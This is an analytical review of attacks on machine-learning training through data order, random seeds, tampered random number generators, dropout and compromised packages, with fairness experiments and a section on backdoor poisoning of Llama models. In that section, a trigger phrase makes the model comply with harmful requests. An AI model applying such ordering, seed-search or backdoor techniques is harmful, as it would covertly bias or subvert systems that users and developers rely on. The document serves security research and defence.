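Suppose a model identifies 80% of high-earning men but 70% of high-earning women, and wrongly classes 12% of lower-earning men and 8% of lower-earning women as high earners. The gaps between men and women are 10 and 4 points, and their average, the average odds score, is 7%. A score of zero means equal error rates for both groups. In the income experiments, Ganesh and colleagues mostly obtained scores between about 6% and 10%.

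Ganesh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 epochs. They did this 50 times with new starting parameters and new shuffles, 50 times changing only the starting parameters, and 50 times changing only the shuffles. Changing only the shuffles produced as wide a spread of average odds as changing both, while changing only the starting parameters produced a much narrower spread.

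They also tracked each run's average odds from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated the correlation between pairs of runs. A correlation of 1 means that two runs rose and fell together, and 0 means that their movements were unrelated.

| Task | Same order, different starting parameters | Same starting parameters, different order |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
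| Smiling | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, with 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. It weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

Runs with the same order had almost the same score at any given epoch, although that score could change a lot by the next epoch. The score was still fluctuating in a run of 3,000 epochs. Ganesh and colleagues trace the instability to the smallest groups. High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share whose predicted class changed between epochs was almost twice that of any other group.

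The most recent batches had the most influence. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained them further on the same sequence of batches. The models' scores drew closer together within 200 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch. The models became fairer when the sequence came from the end of an unusually fair epoch, and less fair when it came from the end of an unusually unfair one.

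### Building an unfair epoch

Ganesh and colleagues then designed their own orders. They chose a ratio between the groups and filled batches in that ratio until one group ran out. They put these batches at the end of the epoch and everyone left over at the start, in random order. Each person still appeared exactly once, so an attacker who can only reorder the data could do the same.

Suppose the data include 100 high-earning women and 200 lower-earning women. With a 1:1 ratio of high to lower earners, the end of the epoch contains 100 of each, and the other 100 lower earners move to the start. With a 1:3 ratio, the end contains 66 high earners and 198 lower earners, and almost all the women left for the start are high earners. In the 1:3 case, the model finishes training on data in which high-earning women are rarer than in the full data set.

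They gave 50 fully trained models one extra epoch in such an order, with ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. This was enough to raise accuracy for some groups and lower it for others. Overall accuracy dropped noticeably at the extreme ratios but changed little in between, so an attacker could alter how a model treats women without much effect on its overall accuracy. The paper shows the size of these shifts only in charts, without giving numbers.

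For the income task, they named the 1:1 version EqualOrder and the 1:3 version AdvOrder, for adversarial order. They tested both on models trained in three ways:

- With ordinary training, one epoch of EqualOrder made the model about as fair as established methods for reducing bias did. AdvOrder made it much less fair than before.
- Reweighing gives each combination of sex and income a weight based on how common it is in the data. It could not counter AdvOrder. EqualOrder also made this model less fair, because the two corrections together overshot and put the majority at a disadvantage.
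- The equalised odds loss adds a term to the loss that pushes the model towards equal error rates. It limited the damage from AdvOrder, probably because it responds to the model's current errors, but the model still became less fair.

The attacker has to know each person's sex and label but, unlike in sorting by loss, needs no surrogate model or access to the victim's parameters. Timing matters more, because the attacker has to control the end of training. In another of the 2023 tests, one epoch in a shared random order brought 1,000 models with different training histories to nearly the same average odds. A final epoch in random order would therefore probably undo most of the attack, although none of those models had been through an adversarial epoch.

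A dishonest developer might not need a special order. Average odds varied so much between ordinary epochs that the developer could save a copy of the model after each one and release the copy with the bias they wanted. Ganesh and colleagues found about as good a selection of unusually fair models in 50 epochs of a single run as in 50 separate runs. Unusually unfair models are presumably as easy to find.

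These results come from small networks. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ganesh (2023) wrote that the immediate effect of data order depends on how much each update changes the model, and that this effect might not persist with the lower learning rates or larger batches typical of very large models.

### Later studies

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found that the random seed had large effects in a much bigger system. They fine-tuned parts of a speech recogniser built around a 2-billion-parameter language model, using 460 hours of recorded English, and repeated the training with six seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, the group the system served worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection as the training data, the six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points,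 so they would have looked equally good in a routine check.

They also trained models with three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90%.

All the runs started from the same parameters, so the seed could affect training only through the data order and dropout. With dropout switched off, 78% of the spread between seeds remained. Ginjala and colleagues say this is consistent with data order being the main cause, but they did not control for small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect, but training for three epochs instead of one did not. The study used only random orders, so it shows how much the models can differ by chance and does not test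 what an attacker could achieve.

A smaller result also suggests that the end of training matters for fairness. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, a 2025 work on image models, fairness scores were better when training ended on the hardest examples, and accuracy was highest when training began with them.

Chance variation on this scale makes an unfair result from one model hard to interpret. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends studying the range of models that a training procedure could produce. In its experiments on yes-or-no decisions, most of the measured unfairness disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between equally plausible models. The paper covers such differences in general rather than data order in particular, but it suggests that an auditor who found a gap between groups in a single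 model could not tell from the gap alone whether someone had caused it deliberately.

### First examples or last ones?

Anderson's thought experiment depends on the first examples having a lasting effect, but the 2023 experiments found that the latest ones dominate. After the first twenty people have been processed, they can influence the rest of training only through the parameters and any optimiser state, such as momentum, so the attacker has in effect changed the starting point. Ganesh and colleagues started their runs from completely different random parameters, yet from epoch 100 onwards the runs that shared an order had nearly identical fairness scores, which is indirect evidence against the thought experiment. Twenty people would also fit into one batch of 128, which is one update out of about 321,000 in a 300-epoch run on the income data.

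Theoretical results for simple models are similar. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved the equations that describe how a linear classifier learns from a random stream of people from two groups. The influence of the starting parameters fades exponentially. With 1,000 input features, a learning rate of 0.1 and data of variance 1, their solution implies that this influence shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 or more for every 10,000 examples. The group that the classifier favours can also change during training, because the classifier responds first to lopsided labels within a group, then to how widely a group's data vary, and finally to how well each group is represented. A run that stops early could therefore favour a different group from one that continues.

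There is evidence that bad data early in training can do lasting damage, but it comes from much longer exposure. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), image classifiers that trained on blurred pictures for the first few dozen epochs never fully recovered. Scrambling the labels or turning the images upside down during the same period did no lasting harm. Ten rich men and ten poor women would teach the model a misleading link between sex and creditworthiness, which is more like scrambled labels than blurred pictures. The damage may also depend on the training schedule. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate after the bad epochs almost eliminated the damage.

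The effect of training order also depends on the size of the network. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then on correctly labelled ones, though a quarter of the later updates still used random labels. Small networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started on the correct labels, while in large networks the difference almost disappeared. The early phase was a substantial part of training in these tests and half of it in their language-model tests. None of this work measured differences between groups of people.

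Anderson's example would be simple to test directly. Researchers could train pairs of models on income or credit data. One model in each pair would start on the ten rich men and ten poor women, and the other on twenty people chosen at random. Both would then train on everyone else in the same order, which should remove most of the chance variation, since the 2023 runs with a shared order had very similar scores. If the thought experiment is right, a consistent gap in average odds would remain at the end of training. Repeating the test with the twenty people placed last would show how much more influence the final examples have. Increasing the number of biased examples would show how many an attacker needs. Runs of only one epoch would give the early examples the most influence, because less training would follow to erase their effect.

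## Do the results carry over to language models and large-scale training?

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an order-only attack on a large language model, or on any other large model. The direct tests used small image and text classifiers. Li and colleagues attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the transformer in *The Order Is The Message* has two layers and was trained only to add. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and comes from the ways large-scale training differs from those experiments and from studies that varied the order of a language model's data for other reasons.

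### How training differs at scale

The table compares Shumailov and colleagues' 2021 attack on CIFAR-10 with two runs on language models: the pretraining of Marin, an open-source model with 32 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | CIFAR-10 attack | Marin | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
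| Training data | 50,000 images | about 6.4 trillion tokens | 1,000 or 10,000 examples |
| Batch | 32 to 128 images | about 8,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 32 examples |
| Passes over the data | 100 | one, plus part of a second | one |
| Updates | about 156,000 with batches of 32 | 192,000 | about 31 or 313 |

Language models are usually pretrained in a single pass over the data, because rereading old text is inefficient when new text is plentiful (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*). The black-box attacker of 2021 copies the data during the first epoch and starts to interfere in the second, so the attack as designed would never reach the interference stage in a single-pass run.

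An attacker might get around this by reading the files before training starts, but the 2021 attack did not need that access. The ranking would also become outdated, since there would be no new epoch in which to refresh it. The attacker could also hold back some of the incoming data and sort it before passing it on. But if they sort 100 batches at a time, each stretch of 100 is still as representative of the whole dataset as it would be after a random shuffle. Some runs do return to old data. For example, Marin's developers finished one pass over their main web text, then drew about 70% of the last trillion tokens from the same sources.

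Text pretraining also doesn't use image augmentation. Freezing the augmentation probably caused most of the harm from reordering in the 2021 experiments, so that harm would probably not appear in a language model.

Large batches average out the differences that reordering exploits, and gradients vary 16 times less between random batches of 8,192 than between random batches of 32. An attacker can avoid this limit by reshuffling, which changes the examples in each batch, but not with the random search used for the 2021 backdoors. A target gradient 1.5 standard deviations from the mean with batches of 32 would be 24 standard deviations away with batches of 8,192, and no feasible number of random draws would produce a batch that matches it. The attacker would have to pick the examples in each batch individually.

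The learning rate also changes during a large run. Marin's developers raised it over the first 1% of steps, held it steady and lowered it towards the end. The final batches had the most influence on fairness in small networks, but if an attacker waited for them in a run like this, each update would move the model very little.

Finally, many machines share the work of loading a large batch. If 256 loaders each supply 32 of the 8,192 sequences, an attacker who controls one loader chooses 0.4% of each batch. An attacker who controls the code that assigns examples to all the loaders is not limited to that share. That code is sometimes unique to one developer. Madsen (2026), in *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises*, describes a loader that his company wrote for an 8-billion-parameter model because existing ones could not store the labels the company needed alongside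 the text.

*The Order Is The Message* lists distributed shuffling as untested and calls scale its most important open question. A large model learns thousands of things at once, and an order that helps or hinders one of them may not affect the others. The effect of order also depends on the amount of data. When the small transformer had only 0.3% of the possible sums to learn from, the order decided whether it generalised. In an easier version with about 26.5% of the sums, it generalised even under random order, and repeating one fixed order cut the training time by only 9% to 32%. It is unclear which case a language model resembles, because it trains on trillions of tokens but may see a particular fact only a few times.

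The same work attributes about 85% of the gradient accumulated over an epoch to the order of the data, even under random shuffling, and argues that these effects cancel only over many epochs. Language models learn well from one randomly ordered pass over their data, so at scale either order accounts for a smaller share of the gradient or its effects cancel much sooner.

### A poor shuffle in a real run

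The developers of Marin came across an order effect by accident. To avoid storing a huge list of shuffled positions, their software computed each position with a formula. For a dataset of N blocks, the block used at position x was

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where a and N share no common factor, so every block appears exactly once. With N = 12, a = 5 and b = 0, the order is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, which looks well mixed. With a = 1 it is simply the order in which the blocks were stored. If a is very small or very large compared with N, neighbouring blocks end up in the same batch, and in an unshuffled file neighbours tend to be alike.

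Near step 190,000 of 192,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, although the mixture of sources had not changed. The developers concluded that the batches contained correlated data. The loss on held-out text did not change.

This accident reordered genuine data in a 32-billion-parameter run without visibly harming the model. But the reordering was mild, because the software still drew a fixed share of each batch from every source. It also came when it could do less damage, with the learning rate about 94% of the way through its final decline and only some 2,000 steps remaining. An attacker could choose a more harmful order and apply it at a more vulnerable point in training.

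The developers retrained the model from step 160,000 with a Feistel shuffle, which scrambles each position over several rounds. The shift did not recur, and the losses on held-out text improved. They had also replaced some of the mathematics data, partly because it contained questions from a test they used, so the improvement can't be credited to the shuffle alone.

### Pretraining on sorted text

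Elgaar and Amiri ran probably the closest experiment to a loss-sorting attack on language models, although they were looking for orders that help. They cut the Pile, a large and varied text collection, into sequences of 2,048 tokens and scored each sequence on the variety of its verbs, the frequency of its words, and the age at which people usually learn those words. For each score, they sorted the sequences from lowest to highest and trained on 300 billion tokens in that order. They compared the results with a random order of the same sequences, using models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and also tested verb variety at 1 billion parameters.

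These scores correlate fairly well with difficulty, measured as the loss that trained models assign to each sequence (0.76 for verb variety, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.62 for age of learning). Sorting by them therefore resembles the low-high reshuffling policy of 2021, which left an image classifier no better than chance, but the language models did not collapse. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order was less stable than sorted order, and its loss began to rise late in training. At 410 million parameters, the differences had mostly disappeared, and the 1-billion-parameter runs followed the same trend.

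Sorting from high to low verb variety, which resembles the high-low policy, removed much of the accuracy advantage that ascending order gave a small model, but this too was far from a collapse. One likely reason is that a batch of 1,024 sequences contains about two million tokens, nearly all in ordinary grammatical text or code, so the model can learn much of what it needs even from a sorted batch. A CIFAR-10 batch with a single label, by contrast, trains the model to give that label to everything.

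Sorting did affect some individual skills. Averaged over the model sizes, the word-frequency order scored about 14 points below random order on a grammar test involving phrases such as "at least" and "at most". The verb-variety order scored about 9 points above random on one kind of question, though not at 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed when the models saw each type of text. The word-frequency order put much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of subject matter. Only the two smallest models had repeated runs.

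These results make it harder to believe that sorting alone would ruin a large language model. But the sorted orders were not meant to do harm, and a deliberate attacker would sort by the loss of the model as it trains instead of by a fixed score. A proper test would take a lot of compute, since training the 410-million-parameter model took about 2,730 GPU-hours.

### Where poisoned examples fall

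The clearest evidence that order affects an 8-billion-parameter model comes from experiments with poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The poisoned examples were harmful requests with the trigger and compliant answers. Each dataset also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, and a larger number of ordinary instructions. Each setting had five runs of one epoch at a constant learning rate. The harmful examples were either shuffled among the rest or concentrated at the start or the end.

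With 100 or more poisoned examples, placing them at the end of fine-tuning worked very well. With 20, the attack succeeded when they were placed at the start but not at the end. This is odd, because one might expect the ordinary training that follows to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues infer that training on ordinary instructions makes a backdoor harder to learn, without fully removing one already learned. Shortening the ordinary training from 10,000 examples to 1,000 did reduce the number of poisoned examples needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect.

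The captions in the same appendix describe poison at the start as "mostly ineffective" and a uniform spread as the most successful placement. The 20-example result is therefore probably a quirk of small numbers, not evidence that placing poison first generally helps. After 100,000 further clean examples, an early backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

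Spreading the poison may work well because more updates then contain it. Twenty poisoned examples and their 20 matching refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so concentrating them gives the attacker about two poisoned updates. If they are shuffled among 10,000 examples, the poisoned ones can land in up to 20 different batches. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attacker also needed more poison when it was packed more densely into each batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest the same cause.

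Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning were much less successful when the learning rate fell steadily to a low value. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the learning-rate setting fell from 16 to 1.

Timing mattered much less in pretraining. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 24%, 50% and 99% of its original training and gave each version up to ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor within four batches. How the poison was distributed across batches did affect how quickly the backdoor faded during later clean training, even though it had worked almost perfectly in every version beforehand.

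These experiments don't test a data-ordering attack, because the poisoned examples themselves contain the harmful behaviour. They do show that a large model can learn different things from the same examples depending on where they appear in the training order. They also suggest that someone who has already poisoned a fine-tuning set gains little from controlling the order, since the victim's own shuffle works nearly as well for the attacker as the best placement tested.

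### Order leaves a trace

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a language model's internal activations reflect the order in which it learned things. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, divided the people into six groups, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about each group in turn. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last about 90% of the time, including people the probe had not been trained on.

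The trace was still detectable after 30 more epochs of training on all six groups shuffled together. The probe was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for other models, including one with 8 billion parameters, and when each stage made only one pass over its data.

The trace did not make these models answer badly. In the fairness experiments on small networks, by contrast, a fraction of an epoch in a new order nearly erased the effect of the old one. A later random shuffle may undo a change in behaviour without undoing everything the earlier order did to the parameters.

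### Which attacks look plausible?

These results are indirect, so any ranking of the attacker's goals at this scale is an inference. Slowing a run looks the most plausible because it needs no surrogate and no lasting change to the finished model. In 2021, single-class batches did the most damage in one epoch, and an attacker could group text by language or source with similarly little effort. The sorted pretraining runs suggest that the model would probably recover, but its developers might abandon the affected training before it did. Marin's developers abandoned 32,000 steps, equal to a sixth of the finished model's training, when they found both contaminated test data and a bad shuffle. An attacker who only wants to waste computing time could aim for that response, although the visible jump in the loss would reveal the attack.

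Reordering the training data seems less likely to cause a large, lasting loss of general ability, because the measured effects of order shrank as language models grew. Damage to a particular skill seems more plausible, given the 14-point drop on one grammar test. An attacker who can replace examples can leave out all the computer code, and the resulting model will write code badly at any scale.

A triggered backdoor built only from clean text looks the least plausible. The attacker would have to imitate an unusual gradient inside a very large batch while the learning rate is still high, and the backdoor would then have to survive all later training. Even backdoors from ordinary poisoning, which shows the model the trigger, can be hard to preserve. In a test by Souly and colleagues, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

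For all three goals, fine-tuning looks more exposed than pretraining. Its batches can be as small as those used in 2021, its datasets are small enough to score in advance, and less training follows that could erase the effect. In the speech recogniser that Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned, changing the random seed alone noticeably changed the error rate for Black speakers, probably in large part through data order. Nobody has tested how much more a deliberately chosen order could change it.

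## Who could control the order of the data?

Someone could change the order of the training data at almost any point between the disk and the processor, but at most of these points an attacker would see too little to choose a harmful order. Shumailov and colleagues list five places for the attack code: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the software that draws the random sample, the manager of a distributed storage system, and the part of the pipeline that fetches batches in advance. They add that different parties may control these components when the model is large. An outside company that runs the training or an employee with access to the machines could also change the order, as could anyone who controls the random number generator or the training script.

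### From the disk to the processor

In an ordinary run on CIFAR-10, the sampling software uses a random number generator to shuffle the positions 0 to 49,999, then divides them into batches. For each batch, the loading software reads 32 photographs through the file system from a disk or a storage service. Worker programs crop and rotate the photographs and place the finished batch in a queue, a step called prefetching. The training script takes the batch from the queue and updates the model.

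| Position | What an attacker there could change | What the attacker would see |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, operating system or file system | which stored example answers a request | the files and the sequence of requests |
| Distributed data service | the same, for one machine or for all of them | the data that passes through the service |
| Sampling software | the whole order, including repeats and omissions | often only the number of examples |
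| Random number generator | the numbers behind the shuffle | only requests for random numbers |
| Prefetching | the sequence and contents of the batches | finished batches with their labels |
| Training script | anything in the run | data, labels, model and losses |
| Outside training provider, or an insider with administrator rights | anything on the machines | the same |

An attacker who controls only the storage has limited control over the order. Many image programs read the labels from a separate list. If such a program asks for photograph 17 and the disk returns photograph 42, the program attaches the wrong label, and the attack becomes ordinary label corruption. The swap leaves the labels correct only if each stored record contains both the example and its label. Text for a language model doesn't have this problem, because the model learns to predict the next token of the same passage.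 A small dataset like CIFAR-10 fits easily in memory, so a program may read it from the disk only once, and the disk then has no influence on later epochs.

An attacker who controls the sampling software can choose any order but may know almost nothing about the examples. To build single-class batches, they need to know which positions hold which class, unless the file stores one class after another. In that case, leaving the file unshuffled is enough. For a public dataset, they would know the positions. The weak shuffle in the Marin run accidentally had a mild version of the effect of leaving such a file unshuffled.

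Control of prefetching best fits the black-box attack of 2021, because the attacker sees complete batches there and can train a surrogate model on them. The attacker also needs storage, because a queue of eight batches would let them regroup at most 256 photographs at a time. Copying all of CIFAR-10 takes about 150 megabytes. Copying Marin's 6.4 trillion tokens would take more than 10 terabytes, and ranking them would take a lot of computation, which the machine's owner might notice.

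### Choosing a seed and choosing an order

An attacker with access to the generator may be able to learn or choose its seed, or replace the generator. Only replacing the generator gives full control over the order of the data.

Fifty thousand examples have about 10^213,236 possible orders. Order within a batch doesn't matter, so with batches of 32 there are about 10^157,897 different epochs. A 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion sequences of shuffles, one for each value. Honest training also reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The Mersenne Twister, PyTorch's default CPU generator, has 19,937 bits of internal state, so it can produce at most about 10^6,001 different shuffles.

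The seed attacker therefore can't design an order and has to try seeds and keep the one with the best result. Suppose the outcome the attacker cares about, such as test error, varies between seeds according to a normal distribution. If φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the best of n tries is expected to exceed the average by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

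standard deviations.

| Seeds tried | Expected gain of the best seed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| all 4.3 billion | 6.3 |

Trying each seed may require a complete training run, and the gain grows very slowly with the number of seeds tried. If an image classifier's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points, the worst of 1,000 seeds would be roughly 3 to 10 points below the average. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, reshuffling by loss lowered accuracy by about 60 points.

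An attacker who can choose only the random seed can't realistically produce the most destructive orders, such as an epoch of single-class batches. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so the chance that a random batch of 32 contains only one class is about 1 in 10^31. All 4.3 billion seeds together produce only about 7 trillion batches per epoch, so trying every seed would almost certainly not produce even one such batch.

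The normal distribution can be a poor guide when training sometimes fails outright. Sixteen runs of the small network LeNet-5 with identical data and settings ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of them stayed below 20%. When training is this unstable, an attacker would need only a handful of tries to find a seed that ruins the model. But the victim would see the failure and probably start again with another seed.

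Changing how a model treats different groups looks like a better use of a chosen seed, because the overall score can hide the effect. In the speech recogniser that Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned, the error rate for Black speakers differed by up to 4.68 points across six seeds. Six values from a normal distribution have an expected range of about 2.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here would be about 1.8 points. By that estimate, the worst of 1,000 seeds would put this group's error rate about 6 points above its average. This extrapolates a long way from six runs, and some of the variation came from dropout.

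The search could also take less compute than 1,000 full runs. The most recent batches mattered most in the fairness experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, so an attacker could take one nearly finished model and try many shuffles of its last epoch. The attacker would then need a way to set the seed for that epoch in the victim's run.

An attacker who only learns the seed can predict the order of the data but not change it. They could work out which batches their poisoned examples would land in, but in fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, spreading the examples randomly already worked about as well as any placement. A known seed is much more useful for defeating privacy protections. Prabhu and colleagues describe this risk in TensorFlow Federated, a library for training one model on data that stays with many separate participants. The library adds random noise to the combined updates to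 hide individual contributions, and derives the seed for that noise from the server's clock. If a participant can narrow the server's starting time to a 10-second window, at a precision of one microsecond, 10 million possible seeds remain, or about 23 bits. It is feasible to test them all offline, and the participant can use the right one to subtract the noise.

An attacker who replaces the generator can return whatever numbers produce the order they want. This attacker faces the same limit as one who controls the sampling software, because the generator receives requests for numbers but no information about the photographs.

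### Default generators and seeds

How exposed the seed is depends partly on the software's defaults. In a February 2026 study, Prabhu and colleagues compared the random number generators and default seeds of the main machine-learning frameworks and the libraries they depend on.

| Software | Default generator | Source of the default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the main processor, Philox on graphics processors | the operating system's random source, but the system time on 32-bit Windows |
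| TensorFlow | Philox | the operating system's random source |
| JAX | ThreeFry | none, as the user must supply a seed |
| Keras | the generator of the framework it runs on | a fixed text, "global_seed", according to the study |
| TF.Keras, the TensorFlow version of Keras | TensorFlow's generator | a random whole number from 1 to 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Python's module for generating secrets, which uses the operating system's random source |

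The entry for Keras is probably wrong. A fixed default seed would give the same random numbers to every user who didn't set one. But according to the documentation of Keras' *SeedGenerator class*, the default is no seed, and Keras then uses an internal global generator. In the bug report *Negative seed values are being generated(integer overflow)*, the user daehyun99 traces the code and finds that Keras draws this generator's starting value at random. The text "global_seed" may only be a label under which the program stores something.

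The other defaults are mostly sensible for choosing a data order. An outsider can't easily guess a seed drawn from the operating system's random source, although a range of 1 billion values is small enough to search if the attacker has some of the generator's output to check against. People weaken the defaults when they fix a seed so that others can repeat their results. The examples in Keras' documentation use 42 and 1337, and anyone who can read a published training script can read its seed.

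None of the default generators in the table is cryptographically secure, so someone who sees enough of the output may be able to work out the rest. Prabhu and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem for privacy, which strictly requires a secure generator. Shuffling needs an even spread of orders, which an ordinary generator can provide.

The study sorts attacks by their target:

- **Seed source.** The weaknesses here are constant seeds, seeds from the system time, seeds from a limited range and seeds that the user picks. An attacker can also tamper with the software that supplies the seed. The study links such attacks to performance, privacy and fairness.
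- **Library dependencies.** An attacker compromises a package that the framework relies on and can then change both the seed and the generator. This adds backdoors and false claims of robustness to the possible goals.
- **Framework.** An attacker who alters the framework itself can also change higher-level functions, such as the one that applies dropout. The study considers this the most powerful kind of attack and the least covert.

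The study leaves backdoors out of the seed category, which fits the calculation above, because a backdoor built from clean data requires specially chosen batches. It is less careful when it suggests that obtaining a seed is enough to carry out the ordering attacks of 2021.

Dependencies are hard to check because they come in layers. TensorFlow and JAX use the XLA compiler for some of their random numbers, and XLA relies on another library, TSL. A company could review the framework's own code and still miss a change two layers down. The study's main purpose was to introduce RNGGuard, a tool that replaces insecure calls for random numbers.

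### Attacks on other random choices

Researchers have shown that tampering with randomness can do serious harm in places other than the data order. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. The method adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input and counts how often the model gives each answer. If the most common answer has probability p_A, the next has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

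$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

No change smaller than R should alter the model's answer. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.32. If tampered noise shifts the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, R grows to about 0.58, although the model is no more robust than before.

Dahiya and colleagues changed the code of PCG64, NumPy's default generator. Of the 64 bits in each random number, NumPy uses one to decide whether the noise is positive or negative. Their strongest version always set this bit to zero, so all the noise was positive. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 28% of those classified the same way with the original and tampered code received a radius more than 1.5 times the original, and the largest increase was 81-fold. For a milder version that changed fewer signs, the figures were 9% and 18-fold. Classification accuracy stayed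 close to normal.

They also report that NIST's standard randomness tests, at their default settings, did not detect the attacks. Whether the tests detect them probably depends on how much output the tester examines. Fixing one bit in 64 at zero lowers the share of ones from 50% to 49.2%. Over 10,000 bits, the number of ones is then 1.6 standard deviations below the expected count, which could easily be chance. Over a million bits, it is 15.6 standard deviations below, which a simple count should catch.

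Such tampering has a precedent in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues recount that the US National Security Agency pushed to include a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard, and that the security company RSA made it the default in one of its libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed a covert programme to weaken encryption standards.

A biased random number generator works well against randomised smoothing because the same distortion helps the attacker in every sample. Shuffling is harder to attack this way because a slight bias in the numbers makes some orders only a little more likely than others, and the batches remain mixtures of many classes.

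The dropout attacks of Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, are closer to data ordering, because they interfere with training. Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who can choose which of the network's internal values dropout sets to zero, but must drop the expected number, usually half, and leave the rest as an honest program would. They tried several ways of choosing:

| Values that the attacker drops | Result |
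|---|---|
| Everything from the first half of each batch | accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 12 epochs fell from 82.8% to 79.4% |
| The largest values | accuracy fell to 10–12% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 1% on CIFAR-100, about the level of guessing |
| As many as possible from examples of one class | the model recognised at most 0.5% of that class |
| A selection that separates one class's examples from the others | that class's precision on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy stayed within its normal variation |

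Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that actually belong to it. The first row shows a crude attack that Yuan and colleagues included for comparison. It discards half of every batch at random, so the model still learns almost normally. An attacker who controls a random choice does little harm unless they use information about the data or the model.

The attack on one class is close to batch replacement. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up about a tenth of a batch, so an attacker who can drop half the values can drop all the values from one class's examples. The layers after dropout then learn almost nothing from those examples, even though the data loader delivered all of them.

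Dropping the largest values requires no labels, so Yuan and colleagues consider it suitable for someone who has slipped a corrupted dropout function into a software package. The attack on one class needs labels, which a cloud provider or a rogue employee there could obtain. Ordering attacks also differ in the access they need, but an ordering attacker is at a disadvantage because sampling software, unlike a dropout function, does not normally receive the network's internal values.

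Yuan and colleagues also explain why someone with wide access might still choose to attack the randomness. For a rogue employee or an outside hacker, changing the rest of the training pipeline is harder and more likely to be noticed. A cloud provider could deny wrongdoing by pointing out that chance might have produced the same selection. As evidence that customers do distrust providers, Yuan and colleagues cite a startup that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019, alleging that it had degraded the performance of the startup's model. A provider's denial would be less convincing if the data were strictly sorted, because chance would practically never produce that order.

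### Compromised packages

Attackers have repeatedly gained the kind of software access that these threat models assume. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. PyTorch's developers distributed a package with the same name for their nightly test versions, and the usual installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI. According to PyTorch (2022), anyone who used that installer to get a nightly Linux version between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. Once a program imported it, the package uploaded system information and private files, including login keys. Stable versions of PyTorch were unaffected.

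In 2024, attackers compromised the publishing process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and then its PyPI access token. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four affected versions. The attack did not exploit a security flaw in PyPI itself.

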